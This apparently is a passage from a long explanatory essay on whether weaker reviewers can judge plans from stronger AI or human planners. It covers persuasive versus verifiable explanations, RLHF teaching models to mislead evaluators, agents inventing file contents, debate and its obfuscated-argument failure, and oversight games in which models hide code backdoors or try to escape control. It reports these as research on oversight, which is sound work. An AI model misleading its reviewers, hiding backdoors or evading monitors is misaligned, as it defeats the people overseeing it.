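
One commenter replied that the argument assumes an opaque AI, but that many programs of the time stored their knowledge and reasoning in a form people could read, and that weaker AI systems could monitor stronger ones. Another answered that most machine learning methods were already hard to interpret. The second reply has held up better, since today's language models are much harder to interpret than the spam filters the commenters were discussing. These models can write out their reasons in English, but the reviewer then has to judge that explanation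 too.

Another reply was that needing human approval might make the plans more reasonable, because an AI that wants its plan carried out has no reason to propose one that people will refuse. The same commenter noted that this also gives the AI a reason to deceive people. Others questioned whether the AI would want its plans carried out at all, since a program could report which plans score highest without considering how people would respond.

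If the planner chooses its summary for the effect on the reviewer, an unusually convincing summary may be a sign of manipulation. Otherwise, the summary may still be wrong, but nothing pushes its errors towards what the reviewer will believe. Armstrong's argument is strongest for a planner trained to win approval from people who can't check what it tells them.

The objection to relying on a planner's explanation is weaker when reviewers can check part of the explanation. Karnofsky wanted the AI to state the likely intermediate outcomes as well as the final one, and reviewers can check some of those early. A council could also compare its engineers' past summaries with what happened to the reservoir. Like Armstrong's small problems, these checks would be poor evidence about a completely new kind of plan, but most of the plans that councils review aren't completely new.

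### Better decisions or just more agreement?

Explanations can make reviewers agree with a planner more often without making them any better at judging plans. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 good plans and 50 bad ones.

| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Total approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
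| Informative explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80 |

A planner who counted approvals would prefer the persuasive explanation, although it doesn't improve the reviewer's judgement at all.

In most of the relevant experiments, people receive a recommendation from an AI system and then make the decision themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews these studies for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone. It reports that explanations often increased people's trust in the AI even when it was wrong. In one group of studies, people did better with explanations than without them, but no better than the AI alone. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so people may have improved just by deferring to it.

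Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. Such an explanation can be useful even when the AI is usually wrong. In one of their examples, a person is right 80% of the time and an AI only 10% of the time, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest alone, so together they are right 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of the time.

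Most explanations in the studies instead showed which features had influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age or certain words in a film review. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI rates a review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the critic goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighting may accurately show how the AI reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right.

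Fok and Weld's table lists 29 results. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was unclear whether the explanation added anything to the AI's recommendation and stated confidence. The difference is sharp, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known, so new experiments would be a fairer test.

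Only part of a plan can be checked the way a path through the maze can. A reviewer can follow a delivery route on a map or confirm that a gate is sound, but nobody can verify beforehand that next summer will be wet. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Rankings are also harder to check. A path drawn to one of three exits doesn't show which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld suggest that showing the shortest path to all three would help, though the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. Similarly, the engineers' explanation of the two-metre plan can't rule out a better schedule that they left out.

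Verification also requires some knowledge. Fok and Weld cite work by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The group needs shared concepts and enough information, and the person with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Reviewers with a weaker world model often don't know enough to do this.

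### Training AI systems to win approval

Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict these ratings, and training favours answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve convincing mistakes, this training could teach the language model to make them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training models with human feedback barely improved their accuracy but led evaluators to approve more of their wrong answers. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story but only three minutes to decide. In another task, a second small model wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to test each one. After training, the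 share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and by 18 percentage points for programs. The models had learned to invent evidence from the stories and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They repeated one version of the experiment with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer improved its score at the expense of accuracy.

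In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They considered this set-up realistic because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents.

The original result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It still shows that people can become worse at spotting wrong answers when a model has learned to please a judge that couldn't check them. It is less certain that access to the story fixed the problem. Chandna and colleagues restored that access for both the model and the reward model. When they removed it again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as its score rose. They also didn't repeat the test with human evaluators. They do accept that rewarding approval gives AI systems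 an incentive to mislead people.

### What the council could learn from the engineers

An explanation gives a reviewer some understanding if it lets them work out things the planner didn't tell them. If the engineers say only that their simulation puts the chance of a flood at 4%, the council may become more confident in the plan, but it can't predict anything new. If they explain that the streets flood only while the river is at its highest, the council can predict that short, violent storms flooded the town in the past and that long wet spells mostly didn't. It can then check this prediction against the town's records.

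The same explanation tells the council what to measure. With the gate repaired, the plan is worth approving if it brings the yearly chance of a flood below 6%:

(flood chance × £10m) + £0.6m < £1.2m

The council could ask an independent hydrologist how much water the reservoir would have had to hold back in each past flood to keep the river within its banks. If two metres of empty space would have been enough in about six of the ten floods, the engineers' 4% is plausible. If it would have been enough in only two, the chance falls only to 8% and the council should reject the plan. Ten floods are a small sample, and the council still couldn't run the engineers' simulation, but it would have its own reason for accepting or rejecting the plan.

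## Can a reviewer find and check the assumptions a plan rests on?

The council could test one belief behind the two-metre plan by asking a hydrologist about ten past floods, without modelling the whole valley. Some planners, and lately some AI researchers, have tried to turn this into a general method. The reviewer looks for the critical assumptions, which are the beliefs that would change the decision if they were false, and checks only those. If this works, a reviewer who knows a good deal about three or four things could judge a plan while knowing very little else that the planner knows.

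### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed a version of this for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look up to 30 years ahead. They had been extending current trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps, which the council could apply to its reservoir:

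1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly were it false. The two-metre plan assumes that spring will bring enough water to refill the reservoir.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. A winter with little snow would do it.
3. Define signposts, events that would show an assumption weakening. The council might choose less than a metre of snow on the hills on 1 March.
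4. Define shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as starting to refill in mid-April.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as a contract to buy water from the next valley.

An assumption is "important" here only if the plan would have to change when the assumption fails. The Army's draft doctrine rested on the assumptions that the Army would fight alongside allies and that its long-range weapons would work. Having to fight alone would not have changed the doctrine, so only the assumption about weapons was important. In 2002 Dewar, in a book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed such assumptions "load-bearing". Signposts should be clear and hard to fake, so the council would do better to read a snow gauge itself than to rely on the engineers' assurances.

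The RAND team looked for the doctrine's assumptions by reading the documents and interviewing the people who wrote them. They agreed on a list of 23, including eight that the documents never stated. The team printed nine of the 23 as examples and thought only the unstated ones among those nine were arguably important.

To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the team told 16 Army officers and RAND analysts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each had to write ten yes-or-no questions that would help them guess what the Army now did. One question was about breakthroughs in weapons technology, which could make the long-range weapons useless. The team had no systematic way to match questions with assumptions, so they did it by discussion. They thought outsiders might be better than insiders at imagining such changes, although listing an organisation's assumptions takes inside knowledge.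 A reviewer could therefore help find the vulnerable assumptions just by having a different model from the planner's.

There is little evidence on how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term could prove that it does. Dewar's book relies on his own experience. One example is a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. He reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. He doesn't compare the results with those of similar plans that nobody had examined this way.

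### How much a check is worth

Suppose the engineers now want to lower the reservoir's water level by four metres. Compared with leaving it alone, the plan gains £1 million if their forecast of the spring inflow is right and loses £3 million if it is wrong. The probability that the forecast is right is 0.8.

| | Forecast right (80%) | Forecast wrong (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
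| Approve without checking | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Check perfectly, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

A perfect check is worth 8 − 2 = 6, so the council should be willing to pay up to £600,000 for it. Real checks are imperfect. If a check passes 30% of wrong forecasts and fails 10% of right ones, following its result yields 0.72 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 5.4, so the check is worth 5.4 − 2 = 3.4, or £340,000.

A second assumption, about the cost of running the gates, could shift the plan's value by 0.5 either way. If the council approves the plan without checking the inflow, the plan is worth 1.5 or 2.5, depending on that cost. If it checks the inflow first, the plan is worth about 10 or about −30, depending on what it finds. A shift of 0.5 doesn't change the council's decision in any of these cases, so checking the cost of running the gates is worth nothing, however much the council and the engineers disagree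 about it.

The council needs only a very rough estimate of the probability that the forecast is right. If that probability is p, a perfect check is worth the smaller of 10p and 30(1 − p), so a check that costs 1 is worth buying at any p between 10% and about 97%. The −30 is harder to estimate, because the council has to predict what would happen to the town with a half-empty reservoir. If it put the loss at 3, it would value the check at only 0.6 and wouldn't buy it. The engineers could supply a better figure, but they want the council to approve the plan. The council therefore needs a world model to decide what to check, though it can be much coarser than the one that produced the inflow forecast.

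Another RAND method doesn't need a single best forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running models hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan performs in many plausible futures. The council could use this method to find how low the inflow can get before the plan does harm. Somebody still has to supply the model, and the runs can vary only the factors it includes.

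### Assumptions missing from the list

Suppose the list leaves out the gate, which has a 30% chance of leaking badly enough to make the four-metre plan worth −30 regardless of inflow. The council checks the inflow forecast, finds that it is right, concludes that the plan is worth 10, and becomes more confident in it. But the plan's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the council should reject it.

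People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people evaluate diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. A cause also seemed more important when the diagram split it into two. A planner who writes the list of assumptions could therefore mislead a reviewer by dividing the safe ones into many entries and leaving out a dangerous one.

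Dewar and colleagues advise working backwards from the choices in a plan to the assumptions behind them. An army that stresses attack over defence could have chosen otherwise, so it probably believes something about the world that favours attack. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals very little, since no army would plan to train bad ones. Dewar also suggests showing newcomers a list of assumptions labelled as everything the planners could think of, because they may add something that seems obvious to them. The angler could then mention the leak, and opponents of the plan would have a reason to search for other omissions.

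But nobody can know when the list of assumptions is complete. Dewar and colleagues expect the list to improve as an organisation repeats the exercise, which helps an army that revises its plans every few years more than a council that votes once.

### Checking an AI's claims at random

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, to a person reviewing a language model's claim. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying, and accepts a claim only if it passes tests that a false claim would probably fail. The reviewer likewise decides whether to accept the model's claim based on specific checks instead of an overall impression.

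In the main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim after a single failure. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting it, regardless of the model's answers.

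Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly (99% in this case), and c the lowest chance that the organiser carries out the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes a round is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

After each round, the organiser multiplies these limits together and accepts the claim if the product has fallen to a chosen level δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier rounds. If there are enough rounds to reach δ, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the chance that the model answers adequately times the chance that the person checks correctly, multiplied across all rounds. Each extra check therefore makes accepting a false claim less likely, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

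With δ at 5% and c at 90%, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks, which Zhang and colleagues contrast with a budget of 20. Checking all 100 requirements twice would be less work, and a person who catches a clash nine times out of ten on each reading would miss it 1% of the time. With 20 random checks, the organiser stays within the 5% limit only if the schedule breaks at least 16 of the 100 requirements. Random checks are good at exposing plans with many faults, but a single fault, such as a leaking gate, can ruin a plan.

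Random checks do much better when any error is likely to affect every check. Suppose a model multiplies two large grids of numbers, A and B, and outputs a third grid, C. The reviewer can choose a random column of zeros and ones, v, and compare A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Using assumed figures for human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five of these checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong C to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplies the grids in full. This result depends on how demanding they assume the full multiplication is; at half that difficulty, it would also meet their 5% target.

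The guarantee against false acceptance also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and a limit on human error that holds no matter how confusingly the model presents its answers. Nobody has yet tested whether people can follow the protocol reliably.

Zhang and colleagues also had one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, review answers from a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by questioning it in conversation without the prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones without revision. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. One explanation the researchers suggest is that Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood. If so, a weaker reviewer may not know which questions to ask.

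### Splitting a verdict into small questions

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer small questions about what an AI agent did, and a logic program to combine the answers. Suppose a user wants a trip for under $800, with the hotel booking starting the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but books the hotel from 15 March and a flight that lands on the 16th. A model asked for an overall verdict might overlook the mismatch. In FormalJudge, the model extracts the two dates and the program compares them.

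To test whether this could detect deception, the researchers collected records of agents that had to read a file and write something based on it. They had broken some agents' tools, so any of those agents that still produced the work might have invented the file's contents. The judge answered 15 questions about each record, including whether the tools had failed and whether the agent had told the user. All the agents and judges were Qwen2.5 models, in four sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

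Judges using methods other than FormalJudge, such as giving an overall verdict, were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62–71% about the largest. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and the judge's size made little difference. Even the smallest judge was right more than 90% of the time about the largest agents.

However, the small judge succeeded with questions that already contained much of the knowledge, because the people who wrote them knew what to look for. The researchers expected a record to be deceptive if they had broken the agent's tools and the agent gave a substantial answer without admitting the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules for detecting deception is almost identical to this criterion.

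On two broader tests, one of unsafe behaviour and one of following instructions, FormalJudge was right 64–84% of the time, even with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. It still did better than every other method the researchers tried. They attribute most of its errors to choosing the wrong questions or misreading the record, and the logic program can't detect either mistake.

FormalJudge also helped agents correct themselves. When Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the agent and saw which rules it had broken, its safety score rose from 71% to 99.8% over three rounds of revision. A planner could use a reviewer's checklist to repair a plan in the same way, but could also use it to find a bad plan that passes every check.

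All of these tests were on finished work, where a judge can look up whether a tool failed. The council has to predict whether the reservoir will refill next June.

### Assumptions that matter together

Some plans, such as delivery routes, break into claims that a reviewer can check one by one, but an argument about causes is harder to divide up. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

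Even if the council could check every assumption, it might overlook one that matters only in combination with another. Suppose the engineers add pumps that can top up the reservoir from a nearby river. The four-metre plan is now worth 10 if either the inflow forecast is right or the river has enough water for the pumps, and −30 if both assumptions fail. Each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the plan is still worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 even if the council learns that the forecast is wrong. The council would approve the plan either way, so checking the forecast alone has no value, and neither does checking the river alone.

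But if the same dry spring would cause both failures, the pumps are no help when the town needs them. The plan is then worth 2 before any check, and a perfect check of the inflow forecast is worth 6 again. The council can't discover this by considering each assumption separately. The Army's 23 assumptions make 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. A reviewer has to understand what could make several assumptions fail at once to know which combinations to worry about.

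## Can opposing experts or AI critics make up for what the reviewer does not know?

A council that can't tell what might make several assumptions fail at once could hire somebody who can. A second hydrologist, paid to look for faults in the four-metre plan, might point out that a dry spring would also leave too little water in the river for the pumps. The engineers would probably disagree, and the council would then have to choose between two experts on a question it doesn't understand.

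### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how novices can make this choice while remaining novices. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal qualifications;
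- their interests and biases;
- how often they have been right before.

Goldman thinks past success may be the best of these, but a council often has no such record for either hydrologist.

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to assess. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. "The gate leaks" is exoteric because anyone can go and look. "Snow on these hills melts too late to help" is esoteric for most councillors. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the novice will also struggle to judge how strongly those statements support the conclusion.

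The novice can still observe how the experts respond to each other. If one hydrologist answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the novice judges the experts' performance, not the truth of their premises. He warns against relying on speed and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can display without knowing more.

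Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. Suppose the council thinks there is a 50% chance that a dry spring would stop the pumps, and that a hydrologist is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. One hydrologist who says so raises the probability to 80%. A second who worked it out independently raises it to 94%. But a second who repeats whatever the first one says leaves it at 80%. Goldman shows that the same applies to someone who follows the first expert only some of the time, unless

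P(second agrees | first says so, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first says so, and it is false)

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's principle is not true in general.

Novices can often find out about experts' interests more easily than about their independence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor studies mainly of drugs they expect to do well, so the difference doesn't prove that their reports were wrong. A bias shared by a whole profession is much harder for an outsider to detect, because the other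 experts will confirm the biased view.

### Confirming a flaw and confirming that there is none

The council doesn't have to decide whom to trust if the critic can point to something the council can check. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano argued in 2022 about how often this is possible. Wentworth had pointed out that checking is sometimes harder than producing. For example, it's easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a reviewer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth was more worried about an adversary, who would look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't.

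Christiano's main example was secure software. It is very hard to show that a large program has no security weakness, because the reviewer has to check every place an attacker could have hidden one. But once someone points out a weakness, another programmer can usually confirm it quite easily. Christiano expected people to use AI systems as critics to find and point out weaknesses. He asked Wentworth for an example of a weakness that is still hard to confirm after someone points it out.

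Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that the flaws are rare. He also said juries are unreliable even though each side's lawyer can point out the faults in the other's case. Another commenter replied that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

The leaking gate fits Christiano's description, but refrigerants fit Wentworth's better. A critic who said in 1950 that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer would have been right, but a buyer couldn't have confirmed it. Even after chemists explained the danger in the 1970s, manufacturers disputed it for years.

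The council also needs some idea of how good a critic is before it can treat the critic's silence as evidence. Suppose it has confirmed the inflow forecast for the four-metre plan, but the 30% chance of a badly leaking gate still makes the plan worth −2 on average (in units of £100,000). If a critic who would notice a bad leak 80% of the time reports no problem, the chance of a bad leak falls to about 8% and the plan is worth about 6.8. If the critic would notice it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%, and the council should still reject the plan.

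### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decide which one wins. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

Chess shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose one program evaluates a position as a forced win for White and another does not. The two programs can play the game out from there, so the judge sees a single line of moves instead of billions of possible continuations and only has to recognise checkmate. If both programs play perfectly, White wins exactly when the first program's evaluation is correct.

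*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises Irving and colleagues' proof that, if both debaters play optimally, debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time answer any question in PSPACE. The work such a judge does can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. As far as anyone knows, many of these questions would take the judge alone an impossibly long time.

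Debate could therefore replace a huge amount of search. But the judge in the chess example still has to know the rules, and that judge can look at the final position, while a council can't see next June's reservoir before it votes. If the debaters trace their disagreement to how fast snow melts on a particular hillside, the council needs to know about snowmelt or find someone who does.

Debate can also fail when the debaters can't trace their disagreement to one step. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number is prime because none of a thousand ranges of smaller numbers contains a factor. The honest debater knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal any factors, and neither debater can say which range contains one. A judge who can't follow the test sees a long argument in which nobody has found a mistake. If the judge accepts it, the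 liar wins, but a judge who refuses all such arguments will also reject correct ones. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability for each part without having to find the mistake. In the example, an honest estimator could spread its probability for the smallest factor's location across the thousand ranges. The prover must then choose a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't do this reliably.

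Their guarantee holds only if the main claim does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Forecasts like the council's may not meet this condition because, by the simulation lemma, small weekly errors can add up and reverse the verdict on the two-metre plan. An honest expert might be right about the total but unable to show that any single week's figure is wrong.

### Judges who lack facts

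In the early experiments, debaters mostly had information that the judge lacked. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI systems also helped in this situation. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges and debaters the same information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from debaters passing on facts.

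Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), rather than a hidden text. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, and said how confident they were. In the consultancy version, one copy argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the judge could question it.

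The researchers collected 507 judgments from non-experts across five experiments with people. They also tested AI judges that score lower than Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks.

| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
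| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement in people's judgments after debate was statistically significant, and the change after consultancy was not. But the people in the debate experiment started worse than a coin flip, ten points below the consultancy group, and the two groups finished only nine points apart. The design also put consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant argued for each statement in separate sessions and a judge who always believed it would have been right about half the time. A council whose engineers usually tell the truth could do better just by believing them.

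Even after debate, people were wrong more than two times in five. A council would want a more accurate reviewer, though it could get some of the improvement by ignoring verdicts given with low confidence. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judgments with those from an experiment on group discussion. In the pooled judgments, people were right 61% of the time after reading a debate. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but these judgments made up only 28% of the total. Voting also helped, but discussion did not. In the group experiment, 63% were right after the debate and 62% after the discussion that followed.

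The results for AI judges were mixed. Of the changes in the table, only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to gain from debate and more to lose from hearing a good case for the wrong answer.

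The researchers also put AI judges on panels, after telling some to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority did so only 8.6% of the time. Seven copies of one model aren't seven independent opinions, which is much like Goldman's problem with followers. When the panels mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. But the researchers also gave members of the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to adopt, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models alone.

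An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a similar result with claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The two experiments suggest that hearing both sides helps people who lack facts, by roughly 7 to 16 percentage points. In both, the judges were choosing between statements about existing facts.

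### Judges who lack ability

A judge may have all the facts and still be unable to use them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with programming problems and with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. Because neither model had to defend a position it would otherwise reject, this compares debate with consultancy more fairly than the test with assigned positions.

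The last column below shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers.

| Task | Proposer and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
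| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it a much better judge of solutions. This is good evidence for Christiano's side of the argument. The critic could name an input that made a program fail, or an example grid that a proposed rule didn't fit, and the judge could check that without being able to solve the problem. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

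Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise its disagreement as if it were a witness statement. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together, it is hard to know which matters more. The researchers also acknowledge that their strongest models worked on the hardest tasks, so greater general ability might explain some of the pattern.

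Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent critique was about as useful to the judge as a full debate. So a council could perhaps pay a second hydrologist for a short written objection instead of holding a day of hearings, at least when the council can check the objection.

Someone can also understand a warning without knowing what to do about it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI buyers negotiate for a used car while another AI system warned them whenever the seller was hiding a fault. Less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal anyway.

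### How far can the judge fall behind?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games against one another, with one side trying to escape oversight and the other trying to prevent it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected chance that an overseer wins a game is

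1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

These ratings are specific to the game. The researchers estimated them from the results and then compared them with each model's general rating. If general ability carried over fully to a game and the game favoured neither side, an overseer 400 points behind would win about 9% of the time.

They also considered chains of oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Each gap is smaller, but every check has to succeed, so five checks that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates for a total gap of 400 points were:

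| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Engels and colleagues also estimated these figures from lines fitted to the results of single games, rather than by running chains. The single-game results for debate are more encouraging. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability rose, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, though, the judges' performance was mostly flat.

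In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because they were better at writing hidden features that worked. They were no better than weaker models at getting a working one past the overseer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told them to be deceptive, so the percentages are poor predictors of how current systems would perform. The experiments suggest that the difficulty depends heavily on the task, and that a single figure for how much weaker a reviewer can be would mean very little.

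### Debates about what a plan will do

Carro, Elasky and their colleagues could score their judges because the questions already had answers. Wargames comes closer to judging plans, since its outcome depends on what both sides do over five simulated months. Each month, the AI and its overseer both submit five actions, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides what happens. But the overseer doesn't approve or reject the AI's plan before it goes ahead. The outcome is also only what the third model judges plausible, and its output was sometimes repetitive. In 12% of the games it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the person the AI tries to manipulate. Winning may therefore have little to do with predicting the real world.

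Some disputes about future effects depend on facts a reviewer can check now. The critic's claim about the pumps concerns next year, but the council could look up whether the river was low in past springs when little water reached the reservoir. However, if one hydrologist puts the chance of the reservoir not refilling at 30% and the other at 50%, because they expect different weather from a changing climate, neither can point to a mistake that the council could confirm. The council might still learn from the debate what the hydrologists disagree about, and that the verdict depends on it.

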